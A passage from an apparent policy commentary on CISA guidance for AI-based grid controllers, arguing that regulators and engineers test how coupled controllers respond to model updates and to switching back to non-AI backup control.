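The guidance lists a higher risk of cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions", but it offers no way to measure that coupling and does not recommend that operators test how neighbouring systems respond to an update. It also encourages operators to keep refining their models with new data, which creates more versions to test. Regulators could adopt the approach in NERC's alert on data centres, which treats a change of settings as grounds for a new review of the surrounding grid. Joint tests could take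 place in the sandboxes RAND has proposed, where companies would try out AI before connecting it to the grid.

CISA also advises operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. This is a sensible precaution, but the switch also changes the coupling. If controller B has a gain of 10 and its conventional backup has a gain of 1, the switch abruptly raises the effective gain of loop A from 0.42 to 0.68, probably in the middle of a disturbance. A controller at substation A that had learned to compensate for the lower gain would then overreact. Engineers should therefore test the backup as a third version and include the switch among the disturbances.
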